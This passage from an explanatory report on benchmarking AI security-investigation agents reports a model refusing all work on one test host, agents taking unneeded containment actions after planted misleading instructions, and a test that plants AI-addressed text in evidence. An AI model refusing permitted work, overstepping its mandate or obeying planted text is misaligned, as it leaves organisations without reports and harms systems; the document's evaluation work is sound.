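The most detailed attempt so far to turn investigations into checkable statements is *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026), a benchmark of ten compromised cloud computers, eight running Linux and two running Windows. The team chose the scenarios using data from 372 real compromised hosts. In each one, they attacked a working computer over a network through a real software vulnerability or unsafe setting, then saved a copy of its disk. The agent receives this copy along with a security product's alerts and scan results. Only 30–40% of the attacker's actions set off an alert, so an agent that only follows the alerts will miss most of the attack. The agent must write a progress file, three reports on what it found and a remediation plan for removing the attacker and repairing the damage.

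Security experts wrote 280 checkpoints, each tied to something specific on one of the hosts. On one Linux server, for example, the attacker guesses the administrator's password, installs a program that mines cryptocurrency, sets up three ways for it to restart, and clears the login log. The server's 23 checkpoints include the mining program and each of the three restart methods. A checkpoint is worth up to three points for detection: one for finding the problem, one for citing specific evidence, and one for attributing the problem to the right cause. It is worth up to two more for planning, one if the proposed fix is correct and one if it is complete. Some checkpoints cover only detection or only planning.

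An agent also loses its entire detection score if it invents a file or vulnerability, and its entire planning score if it recommends a dangerous step without a warning. These rules cover much of the FIN-07 table, including traceability, cause and the order of events. Separate items cover thoroughness and whether the agent expresses the right degree of confidence.

Wang and colleagues ran 23 models in the same harness, OpenCode, with the same instructions and tools. They grouped the checkpoints under 52 capability items in five categories to make results from different hosts comparable. The table gives the scores of Claude Opus 4.7, the model with the highest average, and of a conventional scanner that searches a disk for known patterns.

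| Category | Capability items | Claude Opus 4.7, detection | Claude Opus 4.7, planning | Scanner, detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious files, processes and network addresses | 12 | 85.4% | 61.9% | 43.6% |
| Persistence | 21 | 67.8% | 48.7% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe settings | 7 | 80.8% | 74.8% | 20.7% |
| Software vulnerabilities | 4 | 76.2% | 72.6% | 50.0% |
| Quality of the investigation and response | 8 | 73.6% | 53.6% | Not scored |

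Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 79.0% on detection and 65.7% on planning across hosts, for a headline score of 72.4%. However, on the *SecRespond* dataset page, Wang and colleagues ask users not to combine the two scores. The average also leaves out one of the ten hosts, where the model refused every attempt, apparently because of its safety training. Counting that host as zero would lower the average to about 65%, below six other models. A company choosing an agent might reasonably count it that way, since a refusal leaves the company without a report.

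No model achieved complete detection and remediation on any host. All 23 scored higher on detection than on planning, by between 8.5 percentage points (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 34.7 (GPT-5.5). On a host attacked through Log4j, a widely known vulnerability, GPT-5.5 scored 96.5% for detection, the highest detection score on any host, but 33.3% for planning. The models usually proposed a sensible first step, such as stopping the malicious program, but often failed to replace the stolen passwords, block the attacker's outgoing connection or check that the company's services still worked.

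Models were weakest at detecting persistence, with an average detection rate of 58.8%, compared with 75.4% for malicious files, processes and addresses. On the cryptocurrency server, most models found the mining program but missed a restart command hidden in a settings file, and almost none searched the whole computer for others. The overlooked second scheduled task on FIN-07 poses the same danger.

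Wang and colleagues also tested whether agents do better with a general investigation routine. They based the routine on an incident-response team's experience and included no facts about the ten hosts. Claude Opus 4.7's detection of persistence rose from 68% to 88%, and GPT-5.4's planning score on the cryptocurrency server rose from 26% to 83%. But GLM-5.1's detection fell by 12 points on one host and 11 on another. The researchers suspect that it stopped after working through the routine's categories, although there were traces outside them. A routine that is useful as advice can therefore be a mistake to require, because if a specification had required this one, GLM-5.1 would have complied with it and found less.

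Three models graded the reports: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. Any two of them gave the same score on 72–75% of checkpoints. All three were also being tested, but none gave its own family noticeably higher scores. A human expert then graded ten outputs for each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the models' scores. The average difference was 0.15 points, and the models were slightly stricter. That is good agreement, but it rests on one expert and shows only that the models applied the checklist much as a person would. The models graded from the checklist and the agent's reports and did not examine the disk, so they could easily miss an invented detail that the checklist did not cover.

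The scores date from July 2026, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with the stronger models released since, so it's unclear how much of the gap between detection and planning remains.

### When every item passes

A report could get full marks on SecRespond and still contain many false alarms. The checkpoints mainly reward finding what the experts listed, and the fabrication penalty covers things that don't exist. If an agent called thirty harmless files malicious and none of them appeared in a checkpoint, its score might not fall, because the files are real. All ten hosts are compromised, so the benchmark also never tests whether an agent can correctly report that there was no attack.

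An agent can also reach correct findings and still act unwisely. *Frontier Security Agents Lack Restraint* (Barnes, 2026) reports results for eight models in OpenSec, a simulated environment Barnes built in which agents can contain an attack but also encounter misleading instructions planted in the evidence. Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but they also acted in 45–97.5% of the episodes that they should have left alone. They would have received full marks on a checklist that only covered the identity of the threat. If an agent can disconnect computers or disable accounts, its specification needs assertions about what it does as well as what it writes.

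A report can mislead through its emphasis even if every statement in it is correct. Suppose the report on FIN-07 begins with the clerk's account opening the payroll spreadsheet at 02:40 and a copy then leaving the company. The login from outside and the false password page appear only near the end. The report includes all the facts, gives the correct times for them, and cites evidence that supports them. A manager who reads only the first paragraph will probably suspect the clerk.

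One remedy is to grade the summary separately. *How good are slop vestigators*, a study that compares AI-written investigations with human ones, bases 70% of its score on coverage of the individual findings and 30% on an overall grade for how well the summary conveys the main points of the human report. The researchers also graded summaries themselves, and when they clearly preferred one of two, Claude Fable 5.1 agreed with them 91% of the time. A model can therefore apply this kind of judgment fairly consistently, at least on that study's material.

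The same idea would add a ninth assertion to FIN-07: "Someone who has read only the summary attributes the theft to an outside attacker." The judge testing it would need to see only the summary, because a judge who had read the full report could fill in what the summary left out.

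## Ground truth and how it is made

Two of the eight assertions for FIN-07, the ones about the order of events and about scope, need an answer key. The answer key is the written part of the ground truth, and a person or program grades a report against it. Ground truth is what happened on the test system, as far as the test's builders know, and nobody can write a reliable key without it.

People often use expert opinions and the output of detection rules as ground truth, but neither is ground truth. Suppose a tester acts out the FIN-07 attack and mistypes the clerk's password at 02:13 before getting in at 02:14. The failed attempt is part of the ground truth even if the tester leaves it out of the key. An expert who later studies the evidence may correctly conclude that the attacker logged in at 02:14, but this is an inference from the same traces that the agent will see. The alert at 02:21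 shows only that a new scheduled task matched a rule.

Even when the builders of a test know exactly what is in its data, they still have to choose what goes into the answer key. Lyle (2018), in *Tool Validation*, gives an example from file carving, which means rebuilding files from their contents alone. The testers had built a disk with eight TIFF pictures and knew which sectors belonged to them. One tool's F1 score for those sectors was 1.00, but seven of the eight pictures would not open because the tool had replaced the last sector with noise. The tool looks perfect if the key lists sectors, but almost useless if it lists viewable pictures. Lyle uses both measures, partly because an investigator might be able to repair the files.

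### NIST's Data Leakage Case

NIST publishes test evidence in the Computer Forensic Reference Data Sets (CFReDS). According to Forensic Focus' *Challenges and Images*, the evidence is simulated. NIST made some of it, often for CFTT, and other organisations contributed the rest. Lyle explains that testers create evidence because data from their last few investigations may not contain the feature that needs testing. Treating the output of several tools run on that data as the right answer is also unreliable, because the tools may be wrong.

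The *Data Leakage Case*, on which Evans ran Mulder, belongs to this collection. The thief, Iaman Informant, is a manager, and his buyer works for a rival company. On 23 March 2015 he copies confidential files from a company USB stick and a network drive to his computer. He gives them harmless names such as "happy_holiday.jpg", emails one to the buyer and shares two more through Google Drive. The next day he copies 17 files to his own USB stick and a CD, then deletes them from both. On 25 March he wipes some files, removes some programs and tries to leave the building with the stick and the CD, but is stopped at a security checkpoint.

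NIST provides images of the computer's disk, both USB sticks and the CD, along with the builders' log. It also provides 60 questions, ranging from the computer's time zone to a full timeline of the theft. Each has a "possible answer", and most have notes on where to find the traces. The builders avoided complicated operations, which makes the case good for practice but easier than many real ones.

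### Real, realistic and test data

CFReDS is one answer to the lack of standard data sets. In *Bringing science to digital forensics with standardized forensic corpora*, Garfinkel, Farrell and colleagues (2009) argued that this lack was limiting progress in forensic research. If one team's agent finds 80% of an attacker's actions on its own private disks and another team's agent finds 60% on different disks, nobody can tell which agent is better. Garfinkel and colleagues announced several data sets that other researchers could use, along with a taxonomy for describing such collections.

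The taxonomy separates real, realistic and test data. Real data comes from people using their computers for their own purposes. Digital Corpora's *Disk Images* page, for example, offers researchers more than 750 images of disks bought inside and outside the United States. *Methods for Creating Realistic Disk Images for Forensics Tool Testing and Education* (Peitso and Garfinkel, 2009) describes realistic data as artificial but representative of what investigators find in the field. Test data is made to exercise one function, as with the drives NIST fills with zeros and search terms.

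Someone who builds a disk for testing can know every byte on it, but the disk won't resemble one from an office computer. A second-hand disk holds years of ordinary use, but usually nobody can say exactly what its owner did. Most tests of investigation agents need both realistic data and a reliable record of what happened, because the agent has to pick out the attack from ordinary activity and the tester has to know whether the agent succeeded.

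Researchers have rarely shared the data sets they make. *Availability of datasets for digital forensics* (Grajeda, Breitinger and Baggili, 2017) examined 715 research articles from 2010 to 2015, of which 351 used data sets. Researchers had made 56.4% of those sets for experiments, and 36.7% were real. Researchers created their own data for 160 of the articles but released it for only six. Privacy and copyright law explain much of the failure to share real data, but they are weaker reasons for withholding data that researchers staged themselves.

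### Four ways of making ground truth

| Method | What the key rests on | What it gets wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act out an attack and log each step | The builders' record of their own actions | Steps that failed or that nobody logged; too little ordinary activity |
| Derive labels from detection rules | Alerts | Undetected attacks disappear, and false alarms can become attacks |
| Have experts label the records | The experts' reading of the evidence | Experts can miss traces, disagree, or share the same mistaken assumption |
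| Use closed real cases | What investigators or a court concluded | Nobody observed everything, and the conclusions cover only what mattered to the case |

Acting out an attack gives the builders direct knowledge of it, if they log what they did and not just what they planned. *Creating Realistic Corpora for Security and Forensic Education* (Woods, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes a careful example called M57-Patents. Four researchers played the employees of a small patent-search company for 17 days in late 2009. Some of the characters stole equipment, leaked documents or collected "illegal" pictures, for which the team used photographs of cats. Each day the researchers received numbered task cards and logged when they finished each task, and the team copied every computer's disk.

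The team also recorded missed tasks and equipment failures, and never added data afterwards to make up for them. Suppose the plan was for an employee to delete a file at 14:00, but the researcher playing the employee forgot. An answer key based on the plan would penalise an agent for correctly reporting that the file was still there.

Software can carry out the attack instead, and SIR-Bench likewise relies on replayed incidents. *CFA-Bench* (De Santis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) ran scripted attacks on 13 kinds of network service to produce 20 incidents. The agent must decide whether the attack succeeded, which service it targeted, whether that service was vulnerable, and which publicly catalogued vulnerability the attacker used. Five of the attacks failed, which is useful for testing whether an agent can tell an attempted break-in from a successful one, but an agent that always answered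 "succeeded" would still be right 75% of the time. The network captures, the smallest of which has 12 packets, contain only attack traffic, so an agent never has to find the attack among ordinary connections.

Deriving labels from detection rules takes less work because the alerts already exist. It works well when the question is only whether a record matches a pattern. *Towards a standardized methodology and dataset for evaluating LLM-based digital forensic timeline analysis* (Studiawan, Breitinger and Scanlon, 2025) uses a method modelled on CFTT and includes Windows 11 timelines with the expected answers. One task is to find every entry that mentions a program file, which an ordinary text search can do exactly. Another is to find patterns such as repeated failed logins, which a rule can also define. But a person who has forgotten a password produces failed logins too, so a match does not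 establish that there was an attack.

Studiawan and colleagues score a model's answer by how many words and phrases it shares with the answer key. They point out that "He is 25" and "He was born in 2000" would get a low score against each other even when they convey the same information, and they reduce the problem by requiring a fixed format. That is reasonable for a list of log entries but would be a poor way to grade an explanation of an attack.

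Expert labels are less reliable when the judgment is harder. To decide whether a recovered picture is viewable, Lyle has two independent observers look at it and resolve any disagreement. Deciding whether an unfamiliar program belonged to an attacker is much harder, and two experts may agree because both have overlooked the same innocent explanation. De Santis and colleagues also labelled their incidents by hand, but they had run the attacks themselves and did not have to infer what happened. Expert judgment is most useful for testing the assertion that the records cited in a finding justify it, because someone must judge this even when the test's builders know exactly what happened.

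Closed cases have the realism that staged ones lack, including complications that a builder might not think of, such as an administrator who switched off the wrong computer. But a conviction for stealing a file does not establish when the thief first logged in, and a company that has removed an intruder may stop investigating before it knows how the intruder got in. The investigators may also have missed something that a good agent would find. Closed cases are therefore useful for checking whether staged cases resemble real ones, but they are a poor basis for an answer key on their own.

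### ExCyTIn-Bench

The benchmark in *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed example of deriving questions from alerts. The team, most of whom work at Microsoft, simulated eight attacks on Alpine Ski House, a fictional company that runs on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and exists to demonstrate security products. The attacks were modelled on real ones and included a ransomware campaign and the takeover of email accounts. The evidence is a database of 57 log tables, each with 8 to 139 columns. The agent has to find out how the tables are organised and write queries to search them.

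The team first tried giving a language model the details of an incident and asking it to write questions. The questions were generic, and some had no definite answer. The team then built a graph for each incident. Each point in the graph is either an alert or an entity, such as an account, computer, file or network address. A line connects each alert to every entity it mentions. Two alerts that mention the same account are therefore two steps apart, and an analyst can get from one to the other by searching for that account.

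FIN-07 shows how a question comes out of such a graph. Suppose there had been two alerts. One reports an unusual login and mentions the clerk's account, an outside address and FIN-07. The other reports a new scheduled task and mentions FIN-07 and the attacker's program. The procedure is as follows:

1. Software picks the login alert as the start and the task alert as the end.
2. From the start alert, it takes up to two entities that are as far as possible from the end alert, here the account and the outside address. They become the background to the question.
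3. From the end alert, it takes one entity that is as far as possible from the start, here the program. This is the answer.
4. A language model writes the question, for example "After a login to the clerk's account from this address, which program did someone set to restart on the same computer?"
5. Software finds the shortest path through the graph, from the login alert through FIN-07 to the task alert and the program. A language model turns this path into a step-by-step solution.

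This produced 7,542 questions, of which Wu and colleagues set aside 589 for testing. Each question has a definite answer and a known route to it, although an agent may take another. The same procedure would work on new logs without much expert labour. But the 589 questions come from eight attacks, so they amount to far fewer than 589 independent investigations.

A correct answer scores 1. An incorrect answer can earn partial credit if it contains facts from earlier steps of the solution. The step just before the answer is worth 0.4, the one before that 0.4², or 0.16, and so on. An agent that gives the wrong program but correctly names the two preceding steps scores 0.56. A wrong answer scores less than 0.67, however many steps the solution has. An average of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean the agent got 60% of the questions right.

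Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.487. All three are from late 2025, while GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.293. Claude Opus 4.5's average ranged from 0.491 to 0.825 depending on the attack. Across models, the score correlated strongly (0.86) with the share of database queries that ran successfully, so the benchmark probably measures skill with databases as well as investigation.

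Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with parts of the database removed. They gave it records from either the period of one incident or the full 44 days.

| Data available to GPT-4o | Period of one incident | Full 44 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logs and alerts | 0.260 | 0.248 |
| Logs only | 0.213 | 0.184 |
| Alerts only | 0.459 | 0.382 |

Removing the alerts lowered the score, while keeping only the alerts raised it by more than three-quarters in the one-incident setting. The team expected an increase because the questions came from the alert tables. The other logs were mostly a distraction in this benchmark, but in a real investigation they may hold the only trace of what the detection rules missed.

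In Alpine Ski House, the team found a record of each step of the attacks in the incident or alert tables, so questions based on alerts could cover them. Such complete coverage is unusual; in SecRespond, most of the attacker's actions set off no alert. An answer key derived from alerts would omit those actions, and an agent that found them would get no credit. ExCyTIn-Bench gives good evidence of how well an agent can follow connections between detected events. It gives much less evidence of how well an agent can find undetected events, and none of whether it can recognise that there was no attack, because every question assumes one.

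### A true finding that the key omits

Even a key based on the builders' own log can be incomplete. In the first question of the *Data Leakage Case*, NIST asks for the hashes of all the images. Its answer gives them for the computer, the employee's USB stick and the CD, but not for the company's USB stick. That image's hashes appear elsewhere in the same document, in a description NIST added in 2018. An agent that correctly reported them would give a better answer than the key, but a strict grading program would count them as false.

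The same key also contains times that are probably wrong. The answer about installed programs lists Google Drive as installed at 15:02 on 23 March. The builders' log puts the installation at about 16:00, and the answer about program activity shows the installer at 16:02. Other entries in the list of installed programs are also an hour early. Somebody probably converted the times to US Eastern Time and forgot daylight saving. An agent that got the time right would therefore disagree with the key by an hour.

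A grader should put a finding that isn't in the key into a separate category rather than mark it false. Someone who doesn't know which agent produced it can then check it against the evidence. If it is true, the builders should add it to the key, give the key a new version number and regrade every agent. Regrading only the agent that produced the finding would give that agent an unfair advantage.

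Checking every extra finding takes time, and an agent that reports hundreds of trivial facts could overwhelm the reviewers. The builders can reduce this work by stating which events the key covers completely. A key for FIN-07 could list every login, scheduled task and outgoing transfer between Monday and Tuesday morning, but not every web page the clerk visited. A reported login missing from the key would then count as a false alarm unless a reviewer confirmed it, while a missing web page would not affect the score.

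### An answer that the evidence cannot support

Builders can also know more than an agent can learn from the evidence it is given. One question in the *Data Leakage Case* is which files the employee copied from his computer to his own USB stick. NIST's answer lists 17 files but gives a trace on the computer for only one. The other names come from deleted files that an analyst can recover from the stick. If testers gave an agent only the computer's disk image, it might well have to answer that the employee copied at least one file and perhaps others. If it named all 17, its report could match the builders' answer even though part of it was a guess.

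The question about the full timeline raises the same difficulty. Its answer refers to the builders' log, with a warning that some of the traces may be hard to identify. For example, the employee opened CCleaner, a program that can erase traces of a user's activity, and closed it without doing anything. The traces that NIST lists show that the program ran, but a careful agent might reasonably leave open whether he used it.

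The key therefore needs to record both what happened and what the remaining evidence can establish. This is how two entries for FIN-07 might look if the testers withheld the network capture:

| What happened | What the evidence supports |
| --- | --- |
| The attacker logged in to the clerk's account at 02:14 | Someone used the clerk's account to log in from outside at 02:14 |
| The attacker's program sent the payroll spreadsheet to an outside server at 02:40 | A program opened the spreadsheet at 02:40; whether a copy left the company is unknown |

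The grader should use the right-hand column. An agent that states as fact that the spreadsheet left the company should lose the mark, even though the claim is true, because the agent's evidence could not establish it. Otherwise the test would reward guesses stated as fact, and the agent would make the same guess in real cases where the file had not left.

This column brings expert opinion back into the key, but the experts have an easier task than in an ordinary investigation because they already know what happened and only have to look for a trace of it. A second examiner who doesn't know what happened can then work through the finished evidence. If that examiner cannot reach an answer in the right-hand column, the builders should find out whether the trace is hard to find or does not exist.

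This distinction also affects how to interpret GPT-4o's lower score after Wu and colleagues removed the alerts. The questions may have become harder, but removing the alerts may also have removed some of the answers from the database. An agent that correctly replied that the logs did not contain the answer would have scored zero on that question.

### A test machine that gives the answer away

An agent can also reach the right answer from clues that wouldn't exist in a real case. In the *Data Leakage Case*, the thief's account is called "informant", his computer is INFORMANT-PC, and his password contains the word "suspect". He and the buyer exchange messages as iaman.informant@nist.gov and spy.conspirator@nist.gov. An agent could identify both of them without examining any of the stolen files. These names don't matter in an exercise on recovering deleted data, but they would spoil a test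 of whether an agent can work out who was responsible.

The machine's age is another clue. The builders installed Windows on 22 March, one day before the theft began, and never activated it. Nearly everything on the disk that isn't part of Windows or another program relates to the story. On a computer used for years, a search for ways to leak a secret would be one of thousands.

In their report for NIST, Peitso and Garfinkel explain why ordinary computer use is hard to fake. A personal computer can easily hold more than a million files. The most realistic method would be to pay people to use computers for months or years while software logged every change, but this would be too slow and expensive. Generating the files automatically is faster, but the dates inside the documents and the dates in the file system must then be consistent with each other and with a believable history. Software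 also changes between versions, so documents that supposedly span five years should not all appear to come from the same version. If an unrelated document added as filler contains another person's name, it may suggest a connection that the builders never intended.

M57-Patents dealt with part of this problem by giving the characters consistent interests and having them do ordinary work between the crimes. Software added more web browsing in the same style. Woods and colleagues still describe the result as less noisy than real data.

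Builders should choose neutral names before they start, because changing them on the finished disk could leave inconsistencies that reveal the change. They can then test for giveaways by showing an agent only the account names, installed programs and installation dates. If the agent can identify the culprit or the type of attack from these, the case needs rebuilding. It also helps to make benign cases in the same way, so that an agent can't infer an attack from a virtual computer or a recent installation date.

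### What should accompany each case

Builders can manage most of these problems by documenting them. The *Data Leakage Case* comes with much of what a user needs, and its gaps show what else to include.

| What to record | Why it matters | *Data Leakage Case* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the builders made the case | Users can judge how realistic it is and which actions nobody logged | Software versions, the source of the "secret" files and a log of each step |
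| File hashes | Everyone can confirm that they have the same evidence | Two kinds of hash for every image |
| Clock settings | An hour's error can put events in the wrong order | Time zone and daylight saving, though some answers seem to ignore the latter |
| Known defects | Users do not mistake a fault in the evidence for an attacker's work | Unreadable sectors in one image of the CD, and sectors that the builders erased from the computer's image |
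| Version and changes | A score means little if nobody knows which key produced it | Six versions between 2015 and 2018 |
| Answers that the evidence can support | Agents do not get credit for guesses or lose it for admitting doubt | Notes on some questions, but no consistent list |

Without a record of defects, an agent or its grader might mistake mismatched hashes for a sign of tampering. For example, NIST offers the CD in three image formats, one of which has 16 unreadable sectors and is a sector shorter than the others, so its hashes differ from theirs. The record of clock settings should also include any difference between the machine's clock and the correct time, since two computers set to the same time zone can still disagree by several minutes.

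The version history shows that answer keys need maintenance. The last revision, three years after the first release, corrected wrong timestamps and added entries to the answer about which programs had run. The same agent report could have received different scores under those two versions. Anyone publishing a score should therefore identify the version of the key as well as the evidence.

The people running the agent need the hashes and clock settings before the test, but the test builders should withhold the step log and answer key. Woods and colleagues encrypted their answer keys and gave them only to instructors, because solutions to earlier forensic exercises had spread online. NIST publishes its answers in the same document as the scenario, so a model may have seen them in training.

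## Error conditions and how to report them

In forensic tool testing, "error condition" can mean either a circumstance that the tool has to report, such as a sector it cannot read, or one in which the tool's output is wrong, which NIST calls an anomaly. Both occurred when DCCIdd, the imaging program described earlier, copied a faulty drive. It correctly reported the unreadable sectors, but it also lost readable sectors nearby, which was an anomaly.

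An analyst who gets a read-error message knows where the copy is incomplete, but an anomaly usually comes with no message because the program has detected nothing wrong. Somebody has to find the anomaly by testing and then publish the result.

### Eight wrong sectors

In a 2008 talk, Lyle worked through one anomaly. NIST had prepared a partition (a section of a disk) with 27,744,192 sectors, each filled with its own address. The imaging tool copied one sector too few, and the hash of the copy did not match the original's. Leaving the last sector out of the original's hash did not make the two match, so the tool had not simply skipped that sector.

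NIST then wrote the copy back to a partition and compared it with the original, and 47 sectors differed. Most of these differences came from the test, because the testers had restored the copy under Windows XP, which can write to a partition on its own. When they restored it again and cut the drive's power without shutting Windows down, only eight sectors differed.

The addresses stored in the sectors showed that the tool had skipped the last sector and filled the seven before it with a second copy of seven earlier sectors. NIST confirmed this by building the same faulty copy by hand and getting the same hash. Lyle (2010) lists this behaviour for versions 4, 5 and 6 of EnCase, a commercial forensic program, when it copies a partition in the usual Windows format. An EnCase user who knows about the anomaly can check the last eight sectors with another tool.

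### Damaged and manipulated registry files

NIST tests whether a tool reports problems by giving it damaged files. One set of these files covers the Windows registry, the database where Windows and its programs keep their settings. The registry also holds traces of what people did, such as which programs they ran and which USB sticks they connected.

Windows stores the registry in files called hives. A hive has a header followed by blocks called bins. The bins contain keys, which work like folders, and values, which are named settings inside the keys. NIST's *Windows Registry Forensic Tool Test Assertions and Test Plan* (2018) has five cases with corrupted hives (CR) and fifteen with manipulated ones (MR).

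| Case | What NIST did to the file |
| --- | --- |
| CR-01 | Wiped the bin with the root key, where the tree of settings begins |
| CR-02 | Wiped one bin chosen at random |
| CR-03 | Wiped the last half of the bins |
| CR-04 | Wiped several blocks chosen at random |
| CR-05 | Wiped the header and left everything else intact |
| MR-01 to MR-07 | Changed sizes, counts or pointers to hide keys, values, their names or their data |
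| MR-08 | Listed a key's parent among its own subkeys, so that a program following the tree goes round forever |
| MR-09 to MR-11 | Recorded too large a size for a number, a piece of binary data or a text |
| MR-12 | Changed the format version in the header, which affects how a program reads large values |
| MR-13 to MR-15 | Mislabelled the encoding of names, or used encodings that the format does not support |

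The corrupted files simulate accidental damage. NIST's *A Windows Registry Dataset* (2018), which documents the files, mentions abnormal shutdowns, damaged disks and hives only partly recovered from deleted space. NIST overwrote whole 4,096-byte blocks because real damage tends to affect blocks rather than single bits.

The manipulated files simulate an attempt to confuse an investigator's tools. For one version of MR-04, NIST took a key with at least seven values and lowered the recorded number of values by four. If the key has seven values, a tool that relies on the count will show three and give no sign of the other four. A better tool can detect the change because a hive records some sizes and counts in more than one place, and these no longer match. NIST accepts that a perfect manipulation may be impossible to detect.

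The test plan therefore requires a tool to "notify the user that the file has invalid fields or structures" and not to crash. It doesn't require the tool to recover everything from these files. A tool that recovers very little can pass this assertion if it gives the warning, while one that recovers most of the file without a warning fails. An F1 score for the recovered entries would rank the second tool higher. NIST's priority makes sense for investigators, who can try another tool after a warning but have no reason to do so if an incomplete list looks complete.

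An agent also has to include the tool's warning in its report. If the registry tool gives a warning about an invalid structure and the agent leaves it out, the reader is no better off than if the tool had given no warning. Testers could also use the MR files to check whether the agent's report includes the warning.

### Why one error rate misdescribes a tool

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court set out criteria that federal judges use to decide whether to admit scientific testimony. Lyle summarises these as whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, its error rate and the controls on it, and whether experts generally accept it. A lawyer may therefore ask an examiner for the error rate of an imaging program. The obvious answer is *k*/*n*, where *n* is the number of bits the program copied and *k* is the number it copied wrongly.

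Lyle (2010), in *If Error Rate is Such a Simple Concept*, argued that this answer fails. Part of the problem is sampling, because even a large number of test copies may not represent the drives that investigators will encounter. The deeper problem is that errors come from different sources:

- An algorithm can have a random error rate. For example, two different files can have the same checksum by chance. This happens about once in tens of thousands of comparisons with a 16-bit checksum and practically never with a 256-bit hash.
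- An implementation, meaning the program that carries out the algorithm, can have systematic errors. These occur whenever certain conditions hold.
- A person can make a blunder, such as copying the wrong drive. Blunders are hard to quantify, but good procedures include checks that catch them.

Lyle's example of a systematic error is a hashing program that works on Unix but is then moved to Windows, where the system adds a character to the end of each line of text. The program now gives the right hash for every binary file and the wrong one for every text file. Its error rate therefore depends on the disk, and is 5% if 5% of the files are text and 60% if 60% are. The failure on text files under Windows is a property of the program itself, and an examiner can act on it.

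The disk imaging algorithm reads and copies every accessible sector, and its error rate is zero. All the anomalies come from implementations. The one in EnCase affected eight sectors out of 27,744,192, or about 0.00003%. Despite this low rate, the copy will be wrong every time if the file that matters is in those eight sectors. Lyle concluded that to satisfy the intent of Daubert, a tool needs its "types of failures and triggering conditions characterized".

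Six years later, *Defining, Measuring, and Mitigating Errors for Digital Forensic Tools* (Lyle, 2016) recommended error mitigation instead of error rates to establish that a tool is reliable. In error mitigation, an examiner identifies the likely sources of error and explains how they addressed each one, for example by checking a result with a second tool. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence, a US body that writes guidance for forensic practitioners, also recommends this approach.

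The main objection is that people who depend on a tool still need to know how often it will fail. Someone who runs a SOC with a thousand alerts a day cannot plan staffing from a list of error conditions alone. But they can calculate the overall error rate if they also know how common each condition is. They multiply each condition's share of cases by the error rate in that condition, then add the results.

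In Tsegai and colleagues' experiment, for example, one arrangement dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when every search came back empty and 30.3% otherwise. If every search came back empty for a tenth of a company's attacks, the company would miss 0.1 × 98.6% + 0.9 × 30.3%, or about 37% of them. If that happened for half of its attacks, it would miss about 64%. A company could go from 37% to 64% just by deleting its logs sooner. This calculation assumes that the two rates would hold at another company, which nobody has shown. Still, the two rates are more useful to a buyer than one average from somebody else's alerts.

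### Agents vary as well

Lyle's argument also applies to agents, but their behavior can vary between runs. Given the same evidence, DCCIdd loses the same sectors every time, so one good test establishes the anomaly. A language model usually chooses its output partly at random, so an agent may ignore a failed search in one run and retry it in the next. The tester therefore has to run each condition several times and report a count. Lyle could calculate the random part of a checksum's error from its design, but nobody can do this for an agent.

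The table lists seven errors and a way to provoke each with an altered copy of the evidence from FIN-07. The tester should also run the agent on the unaltered evidence to tell whether the alteration caused the error.

| Error | Test that provokes it | What a correct report does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treating missing logs as a lack of activity | Remove all login records from 02:00 to 03:00 | Names the gap and leaves open who logged in |
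| Ignoring a failed tool call | Make the search for scheduled tasks return an error | Uses another tool, or lists the search as not done |
| Using the wrong time zone | Supply the event log in universal time and the network capture in local time | Converts both to one zone and names it |
| Inventing a record | Remove the record of the program's installation but leave the program | Says that the installation time is unknown, and cites only records that exist |
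| Misreading a true record | Add a record that a cloud backup program started at 02:35 | Reports that the program ran, without calling it theft |
| Giving a false all-clear | Keep the attack, but put its traces outside the time range that the agent's usual searches cover | Widens the search or escalates the alert |
| Following text planted in the evidence | Put text addressed to an AI system in a document on the disk | Reports the text as evidence and reaches the same findings as without it |

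Missing logs and wrong clocks are common. *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language article on AI in security operations centers, describes companies where one server has a slow clock, another records local time without naming the zone, and a third stopped sending logs long ago. An agent working from such records can produce a convincing timeline that puts events in the wrong order.

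A harness that tests whether agents ignore tool failures has to record a failed search differently from one that ran and found nothing. If both appear as "no results", neither the agent nor the tester can tell whether the search ran. Tsegai and colleagues' harness makes this distinction by keeping the server's error message for each rejected search.

Combining conditions makes a test more realistic but harder to interpret. If a tester removes the login records and changes the time zone, either change could cause an incorrect timeline. It is better to test each condition alone first.

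### False alarms in AuditBench

AuditBench, a benchmark that Anand and colleagues published in June 2026, provides evidence about what triggers false alarms. It has 51 scenarios made from the activity logs of Windows and Linux computers. The team staged 25 of them in a laboratory and took the other 26 from OpTC, a public data set from the US military research agency DARPA. Fifteen scenarios contain no attack. Five of those are based on false alarms that an existing attack detector raised on logs recorded before the first attack.

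The study tested five models from 2025 on one triage task and three investigation tasks. The models received the logs directly and had no search tools, so the results measure how well they read evidence but not how well they find it. For triage, the team divided each log into 400-line stretches and counted every harmless stretch that a model flagged as malicious.

| Model | Laboratory: attacks caught, of 5 | Laboratory: harmless stretches flagged, of 21 | OpTC: attacks caught, of 5 | OpTC: harmless stretches flagged, of 145 |
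| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 18 | 5 | 116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 18 | 5 | 115 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 | 0 | 5 | 24 |

Llama 4 Maverick made no mistakes on the laboratory logs but flagged about a sixth of the harmless stretches from OpTC. Anyone who had seen only the laboratory result would have expected far fewer false alarms.

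The false alarm rate also depends on the length of the log stretches being counted. When the team cut the laboratory logs into stretches of 200 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 29 of 39 harmless stretches, or 74%. With stretches of 1,600 lines, it flagged all seven harmless stretches, so the rate rose to 100% even though the number of false alarms fell from 29 to seven.

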